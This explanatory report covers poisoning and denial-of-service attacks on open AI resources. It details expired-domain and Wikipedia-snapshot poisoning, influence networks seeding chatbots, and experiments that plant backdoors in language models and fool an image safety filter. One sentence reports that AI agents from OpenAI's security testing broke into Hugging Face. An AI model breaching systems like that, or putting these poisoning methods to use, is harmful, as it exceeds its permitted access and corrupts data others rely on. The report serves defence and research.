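# Data tampering and denial-of-service attacks on shared open AI resources, and the defences against them

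## What open AI resources are and where they can be attacked

An open AI resource is a dataset, model, benchmark, reference site or computing service that the public may use to build or run AI. Examples include Wikipedia, whose articles developers use to train language models; benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for comparing models; and free services that run a model on request. Many of these resources sit on hosting platforms, sites where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face, which *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls the de facto distribution hub for models whose parameters are free to download.

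The people who share these resources mostly do not know one another, and an attacker can exploit that through data tampering or denial of service. Data tampering is any unauthorised or deceptive change to data that others rely on. Denial of service means using up or disabling a resource so that legitimate users cannot reach it. Where either attack can happen depends on who handles the data, which is usually many people.

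### From a web page to a trained model

FineWeb, a collection of English web text for training language models, is a convenient example because its makers documented it in detail. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from 96 snapshots of the web. A snapshot is a fixed copy of a changing source, taken at a certain time and then distributed.

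The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large sample of the public web about once a month. Between 2 and 18 June 2026 it collected 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The first stage of the path therefore has millions of independent owners, each of whom can change what the crawler finds on their domain. Cesarano and Monperrus treat each outside source as a dependency that may change without notice, and the change enters the dataset unnoticed unless somebody recorded the source's state at collection.

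Common Crawl controls the second stage, collection, by deciding which pages its crawler visits and when. It keeps the archive on Amazon's servers, and in 2026 it also put the April archive on Hugging Face to test a second way of distributing it.

The next stage is curation, in which staff at Hugging Face decide which raw pages to keep by filtering them and removing duplicates. The *FineWeb Datasheet* gives a sample item, a recipe for peanut-flavoured custard that was crawled on 15 October 2021 at 21:20:12. Curation can introduce mistakes even without an attacker. According to the version history on Hugging Face (2024), the curators reprocessed 11 snapshots in one release after finding a bug in how they removed duplicates.

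Hugging Face both curates FineWeb and runs the platform that hosts it, whereas most people who publish datasets there have no control over the site. Other users can also upload copies. At least one unrelated account carries a copy of FineWeb's description page, and anyone who downloads from such an account depends on its owner as well as the original curators.

Many users then make a local copy. The University of Washington's *FineWeb-Edu* page lists the location of a shared copy of FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, on the university's computing clusters. Purdue University keeps 6.5 terabytes of text from Common Crawl's January 2026 archive, which it downloaded on 7 March. At this stage, the cluster's administrators and whoever wrote the download tool control the data.

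The last stage, training, belongs to the model's developer. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, summarising a November 2025 investigation by *The Atlantic*, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that train on Common Crawl's archives. (Common Crawl has disputed the magazine's charge that it lied to publishers.)

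One user's dataset on Hugging Face contains a text about depression in adolescents that Common Crawl copied in September 2018 and that the user obtained through FineWeb-Edu. The row still includes the page's original address and the name of the archive file, so an investigator could trace the text back to its source. The software is harder to trace. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that developers commonly use to build and run AI systems, and found that these depend on 11,508 other packages, roughly 392 million lines of code in all. Someone could change the data through any of that code that handles it.

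### Indexes, snapshots, reading and writing

Common Crawl and FineWeb distribute the text itself. Other publishers distribute only a dataset index, a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the data. LAION-5B, an index for training image models, has five billion entries, each with the address of an image and a caption. The images total several hundred terabytes. Publishers distribute indexes because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023).

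An index can be written as a list of pairs (url_i, c_i), where c_i is the caption or label. The maintainer saw item i at time t_i, and the user fetches it at some later time t_i′. The index fixes the address and caption but not the picture, so whoever controls the address between t_i and t_i′ can swap the picture (split-view poisoning). A snapshot prevents this because every user receives the item as it stood at t_i, but it also preserves any malicious edit made a few minutes earlier (frontrunning poisoning).

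Who can read or write to a resource matters as much as its format. Reading means downloading a file or querying a model, and writing means changing what other people will receive. Nearly everyone may read FineWeb, but only its curators may write to the official copy. Because the curators draw on web pages that millions of strangers can write to, those strangers have a narrow, indirect way to change FineWeb.

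### Integrity and availability

Security specialists usually judge a system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality matters less for data that everyone may read. Integrity means the data are what they should be. Access Now's *Artificial insecurity* explains that availability means systems are accessible and working when they should be.

Tampering damages a resource's integrity. If someone changes the quantities in the custard recipe before the crawler arrives, users can still download FineWeb, but its copy of the recipe is wrong. A denial-of-service attack targets availability instead. If someone floods the hosting platform with traffic, the recipe stays correct but nobody can download it. The attack is called a distributed denial of service when the traffic comes from many machines at once.

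Tampering with data requires write access somewhere along the path, but overloading a service often requires only the read access that the public already has.

| Stage | Who controls it | How tampering could happen | How denial of service could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Website owners and editors | Someone changes a page before the crawl | An overloaded site returns nothing to the crawler |
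| Collection | Common Crawl | An intruder alters the archive | A flood of requests blocks the archive |
| Curation | Hugging Face's dataset team | An intruder changes the filters or their software | An intruder disables the processing machines |
| Hosting | Hugging Face as platform | Someone replaces files or uploads a deceptive copy | Mass downloads slow or stop the site |
| Download | Cluster administrators, authors of download tools | Someone alters the local copy or the tool | Someone fills the shared storage |
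| Training | The model's developer | An insider edits the training files | Someone occupies the computing cluster |

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that models trained on it misbehave. For example, a seller might plant hundreds of web pages praising a useless medicine in the hope that chatbots will later recommend it. One possible result of poisoning is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A spam filter with a backdoor might work perfectly on ordinary mail but let through any message that contains one odd phrase. Ordinary testing will probably miss this, since testers have no reason to try the phrase.

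Data tampering can also be a denial-of-service attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an availability attack as deliberate interference with other people's timely and reliable access to a system's services, and includes poisoning that serves this purpose. With a denial-of-service backdoor, for example, the model produces gibberish when its input contains the trigger, although the server stays up. The attacker's route matters more to a defender than the label, because checks on the training data might help against a backdoor, while extra server capacity does nothing.

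### Who attacks, and for what

Vandals want amusement or attention and may never think about AI. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, according to Carlini and colleagues, so a random prank reaches a training set only if a snapshot is taken before editors undo it.

A competitor could make a rival's dataset look unreliable, or raise its own ranking by interfering with a public benchmark. Criminals want money, and login credentials are easy to sell or use. Early in 2026, attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a software package for connecting programs to language models. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the release sent the attackers cloud credentials and other secret keys.

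States could influence what chatbots tell millions of people about a war or an election, or plant a backdoor in a model that a foreign ministry will later adopt. It is hard to establish how often anyone does this. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. Cyber agencies from eight countries later joined in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance on the risks of using other people's data and models. The guidance states that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it does not name the attackers or the victims. This is a good reason to take the threat seriously, but not enough evidence to estimate its size.

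Some of the damage is unintentional. A careless scraper is a program that copies a site as fast as it can, often to collect training data, and its operator gets the data whether or not the site suffers. *The DPG Defence Playbook*, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's guide for open projects, describes the resulting bandwidth spikes, rising costs and poorer access for human readers. To a volunteer who maintains such a site, this may look just like a deliberate denial-of-service attack.

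Autonomous AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one, can work for any of these parties. They can also cause harm that no outside attacker planned. Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's own security testing. An agent of this kind gains whatever serves its assigned task, such as a password, a file or computing time, rather than money or fame.

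### Four defences and when they act

Obfuscation works while the attacker is still looking for a target, cryptography and reputation work before anyone gets access, and sanctions work after the attack. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) warns that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. Each of the four defences faces some form of this conflict.

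Obfuscation means making valuable data, or how they are collected, hard for an attacker to find or read. For example, a curator might keep secret which sites the next version of a dataset will include. But researchers value FineWeb partly because they can see where its text came from, and the details that let them check an item also help an attacker choose a target. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with no inside knowledge, only the curator's published list of addresses. Common Crawl announces its exact crawl dates only afterwards, but anyone who reads a few announcements can see the monthly pattern.

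Several cryptographic tools can help protect shared data. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. The makers of a benchmark might encrypt its answers to keep crawlers from collecting them for training sets. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes, even a single comma. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. If Hugging Face signed a list of FineWeb's hashes, a student could confirm that a copy from a stranger's account matches the original. The US National Security Agency and its partners recommend using digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions of data, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*.

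Encryption is poorly suited to open resources, because a key that everyone holds does not restrict access. Hashes and signatures are a better fit, since they leave the data open to read. But NCSC New Zealand points out that they verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. If someone alters a recipe before the crawl, the altered version still gets a valid hash.

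Reputation-gated access gives people rights to read, write or query according to their record. A platform could, for instance, hold back uploads from new accounts until a moderator has reviewed them. Openness creates two problems for this defence. Newcomers have no record, yet they are among the people an open resource exists to serve. Free registration also lets an attacker secretly run many accounts, known as Sybil accounts, and use them all to praise a harmful dataset.

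Retroactive sanctions are penalties imposed after an attack has been detected and traced, such as bans, deletions and lawsuits. On 24 November 2026, researchers at the security firm JFrog found a new Hugging Face account offering a fake language model that stole credentials. Five hours after the first upload, the account had a new name and a second malicious model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The response was quick, but it did not prevent another account from doing the same.

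Sanctions also work less well once data has been copied. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* argues that publishers lose control of their text, and credit for it, once an AI company has copied it. A curator who wants to withdraw a poisoned file has much the same problem. Hugging Face once removed certain domains from FineWeb after a legal notice, but a removal like that changes only the official version. A copy on a university's disks stays as it was until an administrator replaces it.

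## Changing data between collection and download

Researchers knew well before 2023 that a small amount of bad training data can change how a model behaves, but most assumed that the attacker had already inserted it. Carlini and colleagues asked how an outsider could insert it without guessing which parts of the web a dataset's makers will collect. They found two ways, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning. Both rely on public information, either the addresses in an index or the timetable of a snapshot.

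### Buying an expired domain

The operator of a website leases its domain name through a registrar, a company that sells domain names. If the operator does not renew the lease, the name expires and anyone can buy it, but a dataset index that lists images on the site does not change.

Suppose that a photographer's site held 500 captioned pictures of dogs in 2021, and that LAION-400M, an index of 408 million captioned images, lists them all. A year later the photographer gives up the domain, and a stranger buys it and puts other pictures at the old addresses. A student who then downloads the dataset gets the stranger's pictures under the photographer's captions, and the download tool reports no error because every address still returns an image. The stranger does not need to know when the student will download the dataset, because the false pictures stay in place for as long as the stranger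 pays for the domain.

The attacker cannot change the captions or the list of addresses, but can search the public index for expired domains whose captions already suit the attack.

To measure the opportunity, Carlini and colleagues took ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and called a domain expired only if all four lookups failed. They called it buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale, leaving out names that speculators were holding. These are their figures for five of the ten:

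| Dataset | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
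| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones can be vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000. Collecting the image addresses had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains collected early had expired before the release.

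A much smaller budget would be enough. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, that is at least 40,800 images. In the researchers' simulation, about a fortieth of that number, 1,000 images, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

Controlling the images matters little if people no longer download them, and some of these indexes were years old. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and ran a server that logged every request for twelve months from August 2022. The server answered with a "not found" error, so it poisoned nobody's data. It received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted a full download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images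 they controlled in a dataset, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset.

The researchers report more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the monthly rates in the table are a better guide than the total. Even these rates are probably too low, because the method misses anyone who spreads a download over several machines or takes only a subset. The largest indexes are mostly used to make subsets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en.

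Researchers have looked for real attacks of this kind, which should show up as domains that changed hands after the index was published and whose images also changed. In CC-3M, for which they had the original pictures, they found one such domain with more than ten images. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image. They found no match in LAION-400M, but the search there was harder because some 183 million images had changed in some way by August 2022. They examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They would probably have noticed a large attack, but might well have missed someone who swapped a thousand images on a few obscure domains.

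### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia is harder to attack in this way because nobody can buy an article, and editors soon undo most vandalism. But Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site, so developers get the text from snapshots it provides, known as dumps. A malicious edit that is in place when the page is copied stays in that dump permanently.

The attacker therefore has to predict when the copying will happen. At the time of the study, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. It sorted the articles by their identification numbers and divided them among several programs, each of which worked through its share in order. The whole run took nearly a day. Wikimedia published live statistics that showed when a run had started, and the programs kept nearly the same pace from one run to the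 next. An article that came up nine hours into the last run would come up about nine hours into the next:

t_i = t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_i is the time when article i will enter the new snapshot, and t_0 is the time when the new run starts. The terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times for the previous run.

Wikimedia did not publish t_i,prev, the time at which each article was copied for the previous snapshot, but Carlini and colleagues could estimate it from the public record of edits. If the snapshot contains an edit from 14:10 but lacks one from 17:30, the article was copied between those times. Neighbouring articles narrow the range, since a program that works in order must have copied article 5,000 before article 5,001. The estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and using them to predict copying times in the next run usually added an error of no more than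 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore time an edit to within about an hour of when the article would be copied.

Wikipedia editors do not always reverse a change within an hour. The researchers measured how long reversals took across 18 months of edits, from January 2021 to June 2022. Half came within about five minutes, while roughly 32% took more than an hour.

The attacker faces a trade-off. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives editors time to undo it. Carlini and colleagues let a stand for the shift between the predicted copying time and the moment of the edit, and calculated the share of edits that would end up in the snapshot:

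A(a) = (1/|D|) × Σ_i [1 − p_rev(i, a)] × [1 − late(i, a)]

D is the set of articles and |D| is their number. The term p_rev(i, a) is the probability that somebody reverses the edit before the article is copied, and late(i, a) equals 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. An edit contributes to the total only if it is on time, in proportion to its chance of surviving. The researchers used values that were pessimistic for the attacker. They treated an edit as late if it came after the earliest possible copying time, and they required an on-time edit to survive until the latest possible one.

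With the best choice of a, the result was 6.5% for the English Wikipedia. This figure is closer to the chance that one well-timed edit gets through than to the share of Wikipedia that someone could actually corrupt. To corrupt 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit every article in about a day, and Wikipedia's IP bans and edit rate limits, which the study left out, would stop that long before the end. On the other hand, the study allowed only one attempt per article, whereas an attacker targeting a single article can restore the edit each time it is reverted.

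Carlini and colleagues also made no edits themselves, because testing the attack would have harmed Wikipedia and its volunteers. They recognised reversals by typical phrases in editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the edit immediately before it. The speeds they measured therefore apply only to the edits that were reversed in those months, a good part of which were presumably crude vandalism, and a plausible error such as a wrong date could last much longer.

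Other languages were often easier targets. The team repeated the calculation for 35 of them and got rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The rate was higher than in English for 22 of the 35. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the timing of its snapshots is easier to predict. Some of the very low rates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may come from the cautious method, which works poorly where edits are rare. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages that have little other text online.

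### Changes since 2023

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six then added cryptographic hashes of the images to their indexes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the scripts people used to download them never checked the hashes. A downloader that does check will reject swapped images, but also images that their owners have merely resized. The researchers added hash checking as an option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their server.

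Three indexes released after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still had no cryptographic hashes in 2023. VGG Face and COYO-700M also lacked them.

Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, mainly to make them more reliable. In January 2026 it dropped the mid-month run, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, but a poisoned snapshot remains the newest one for longer.

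Wikimedia now also offers a new kind of export. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* describes a design in which a stream of edits feeds a large table, and a program later writes the snapshot files from that table. In a trial run, writing the complete history of the English Wikipedia took about 26 hours, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. The old formula depends on each article having its own copying time. If the new program reads every article from the same state of the table, all articles share one cut-off and the formula no longer applies. That would not necessarily make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to predict only one moment instead of millions.

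Wikimedia has deprecated most of the old system's text files but has no plan to remove "pages-articles", a widely used file that contains the articles along with templates and some other pages. For that file, the 2023 analysis may still hold, apart from the missing mid-month run.

Some developers no longer use the public snapshots. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, supplies monthly snapshots for free and daily ones to paying customers. It also sells a live feed of changes that developers can use to keep an existing copy up to date. A developer who applies every change also receives the reversal of a malicious edit, if the reversal arrives before training starts.

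Neither Carlini and colleagues in 2023 nor the cyber agencies in 2026 named a victim of either attack. Far more evidence exists about people who publish material on their own sites and wait for AI companies to collect it.

### Flooding the open web

An influence network can publish large numbers of its own pages for crawlers and search engines to find, without changing anyone else's. This is tampering only in a loose sense, because the pages contain exactly what their publisher wrote. The network deceives readers through how it presents the material, such as by posing as a news outlet or a charity, or by making many copies of one claim look like independent reports.

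The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces no original content, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, cites earlier investigations that found the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers now call this tactic "LLM grooming".

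A web page can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways that people often confuse. The developer may have trained the model on the page, or the chatbot may find it through a web search while writing an answer. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, is about "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots". The difference matters because a company can block a website from its chatbot's searches in minutes, but it cannot easily remove a page's influence from a model already trained on it.

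NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which appeared later that year, disputes the figure because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

For the critique, researchers ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and just four of those used the link to support the false claim. Nearly all the links came in answers to very narrow questions, such as those on detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia that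 no mainstream outlet had covered. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever exists.

That explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out manipulation. An influence network can look for data voids and fill them, and the researchers acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose. Thirteen English questions on a single day are also a small sample.

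The British think tank Demos found a larger effect in a study that Euronews reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Demos tested five models in English, French and German on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. One claim was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. In 16.6% of the responses, the model endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. In a further 30.9%, it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% it rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

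Part of the gap between 5% and 16.6% arises because the two tests counted answers differently. In the 2025 test, about ten answers presented Pravda sites as one side in a set of conflicting reports. Demos would probably have counted those, which would raise the 5% to about 7%. Demos also drew every question from the propaganda, so it tested the sort of obscure claim for which a data void is likely. It did not always test what the public uses. OpenAI replied that the model in question was available only to developers and had since been retired. Nilsson-Julien's account does not separate the effect of searching from that of training, so the study is weak evidence that anyone has poisoned a training set.

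For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at training data directly. It searched Common Crawl and found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a machine-readable list of its pages, which makes it easy for crawlers to copy them. Still, 40,000 pages are only 0.002% of the roughly two billion in a single monthly crawl, and the 40,000 had built up over many months.

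A model does not necessarily learn the text in the archive. DFRLab tested this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that has not been trained as a chatbot. The team gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. It completed a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had copied that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

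A Chinese operation, Glassbridge, failed because many of its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive stored empty pages. Press releases on the same sites loaded without the script, and the model reproduced one of them nearly verbatim.

The test could not work for the Pravda network itself, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab still expects that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, which goes further than its evidence. Being able to recite an RT article does not necessarily mean that a model presents the article's claims as true, and a model may still have picked something up from an article it cannot recite.

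The best evidence that slanted text in training data changes a model's answers concerns ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, combines six studies. Waight and colleagues found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in training collections, and training a model further on such text made it more favourable towards the Chinese government. They also found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The further training is the more convincing evidence, since a difference between languages could have many other causes. But governments run these outlets mainly to influence people, and did so long before chatbots existed. The results show that slanted text can change a model's answers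 when there is a lot of it, but not that a network of disguised websites has achieved this.

The share of state media in web training data varies greatly by language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for state media and extracted 118 million articles. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, compared with 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, so a few governments supply a sizeable part of the text a model can learn from in those two languages.

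The mix of English state media pages has also changed without any attacker. The share from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when independent outlets began to block crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold. Some of the rise comes from the labels, because Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

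Li and colleagues also tested retrieval. When they gave a model articles from a country's state media and asked it about a territorial dispute, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was largest when the articles were in English and meant for foreign readers.

At least one developer filters its training data for this reason. *TildeOpen LLM* describes extra filtering of Russian-language text to remove state propaganda, and the developers know of no earlier model whose makers did this. A filter for Russian text would not by itself catch the 40,000 English pages that DFRLab found.

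## How much corrupted data is enough to change a model

The 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found make up about 0.002% of a monthly crawl. In experiments, much smaller shares have been enough to teach a model one particular behaviour, though 0.002% may well be too little to shift the general slant of a model's output.

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, with 0.1% a typical figure. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, far more than most outsiders could plant. If the required percentage stays the same, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

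### A backdoor from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that view by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

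The researchers planted a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. Many other backdoors show up only after further training.

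To detect gibberish they used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave token x_i, given the tokens before it. A model that always chose between 20 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

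The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. With 250, the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens for the largest model. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 poisoned documents for the largest model.

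Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution and explain why the extra clean text does not help. Another likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else, so clean text contains nothing that contradicts the pattern.

The researchers checked the result with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the midpoint of its original run, using data that contained between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It also depended somewhat on how those examples were spread across batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Poisoned examples had less effect when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate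 adjustments to learn the behaviour.

They found much the same in fine-tuning, a shorter, later stage of training on selected examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. The curve that fits these runs has the form

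β ∝ log(log n / log(1/s))

where β is the number of poisoned examples needed, n is the size of the dataset and s is the success rate. For a success rate of 80%, a hundredfold increase in n, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises β by only about 15%. The size of each training adjustment mattered far more. When the researchers made it 16 times smaller, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

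The backdoors faded with further training on clean text. In the Pythia experiments, their success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but three runs were too few to establish a pattern.

### A chosen mistake in an image model

An attacker may want a model to get one particular picture wrong, without using a trigger. Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on LAION-400M. They picked captions whose images were hosted on domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced 1,000 of those images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an OpenCLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. The attack succeeded in 60% of attempts.

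Their second target was the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They tried to make the filter classify a chosen picture as not safe for work, and succeeded more than 90% of the time with another 1,000 poisoned images. Someone could use this to get a harmless picture blocked, which is a small denial of service.

Earlier attacks on this type of model used datasets of three million images and assumed that the attacker could also write the captions. Carlini and colleagues used more than a hundred times as many images and did not change any captions. They did not vary the number of poisoned images, so their experiment shows that 1,000 is enough for these two goals but not whether 100 would be.

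### Damage to a model's general quality

Some attackers might want to make a model worse at everything, for example to ruin a rival's dataset. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison that takes. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, adding made-up chats in which the reply was either random text or a French translation of an English document. They compared each poisoned model with a clean twin that had the same design and the same amount of training, and tested both on clean text:

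Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

P is perplexity on the clean text, ε is the share of poison in the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. A Δ of 0.05 means the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher than its twin's.

The simplest theory predicts that a is 2. Take a model with a single parameter θ whose loss (its average error) on clean data is ½hθ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Suppose the poison adds a constant pull g, so that its loss is gθ. Training on the mixture then minimises

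(1 − ε) × ½hθ² + ε × gθ

For small ε, the minimum lies at about θ = −εg/h, so the parameter moves in proportion to the poison. But the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance, by ½h × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h). Halving the poison would therefore cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters, provided the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum.

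In the trained models, the exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. A smooth theory allows only whole-number powers of ε, so one of its assumptions must fail in practice.

Their explanation starts from the fact that data contain many rare, weak patterns, which a model learns late or never. Let τ be the cutoff beyond which the model has not yet learned the patterns. Raising τ shrinks the error from missing clean patterns, in proportion to τ^(−β), where β is now a constant that describes how fast this error falls. But it also gives the poison more influence, in proportion to ε × τ^γ. The two errors balance when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Each is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and since the loss grows with the square of the error,

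a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β were 2 and γ were 1, a would be 4/3, and halving the poison would still leave 40% of the damage. In practice, training time sets the cutoff, since a model that trains longer picks up weaker patterns but also absorbs more of the poison.

The power law is based on direct measurements, but this explanation is still a hypothesis. It requires an unusually large number of weak patterns, and Halder and colleagues found signs of this in one model with 168 million parameters. It also assumes that training happens to stop near the point where the two errors balance.

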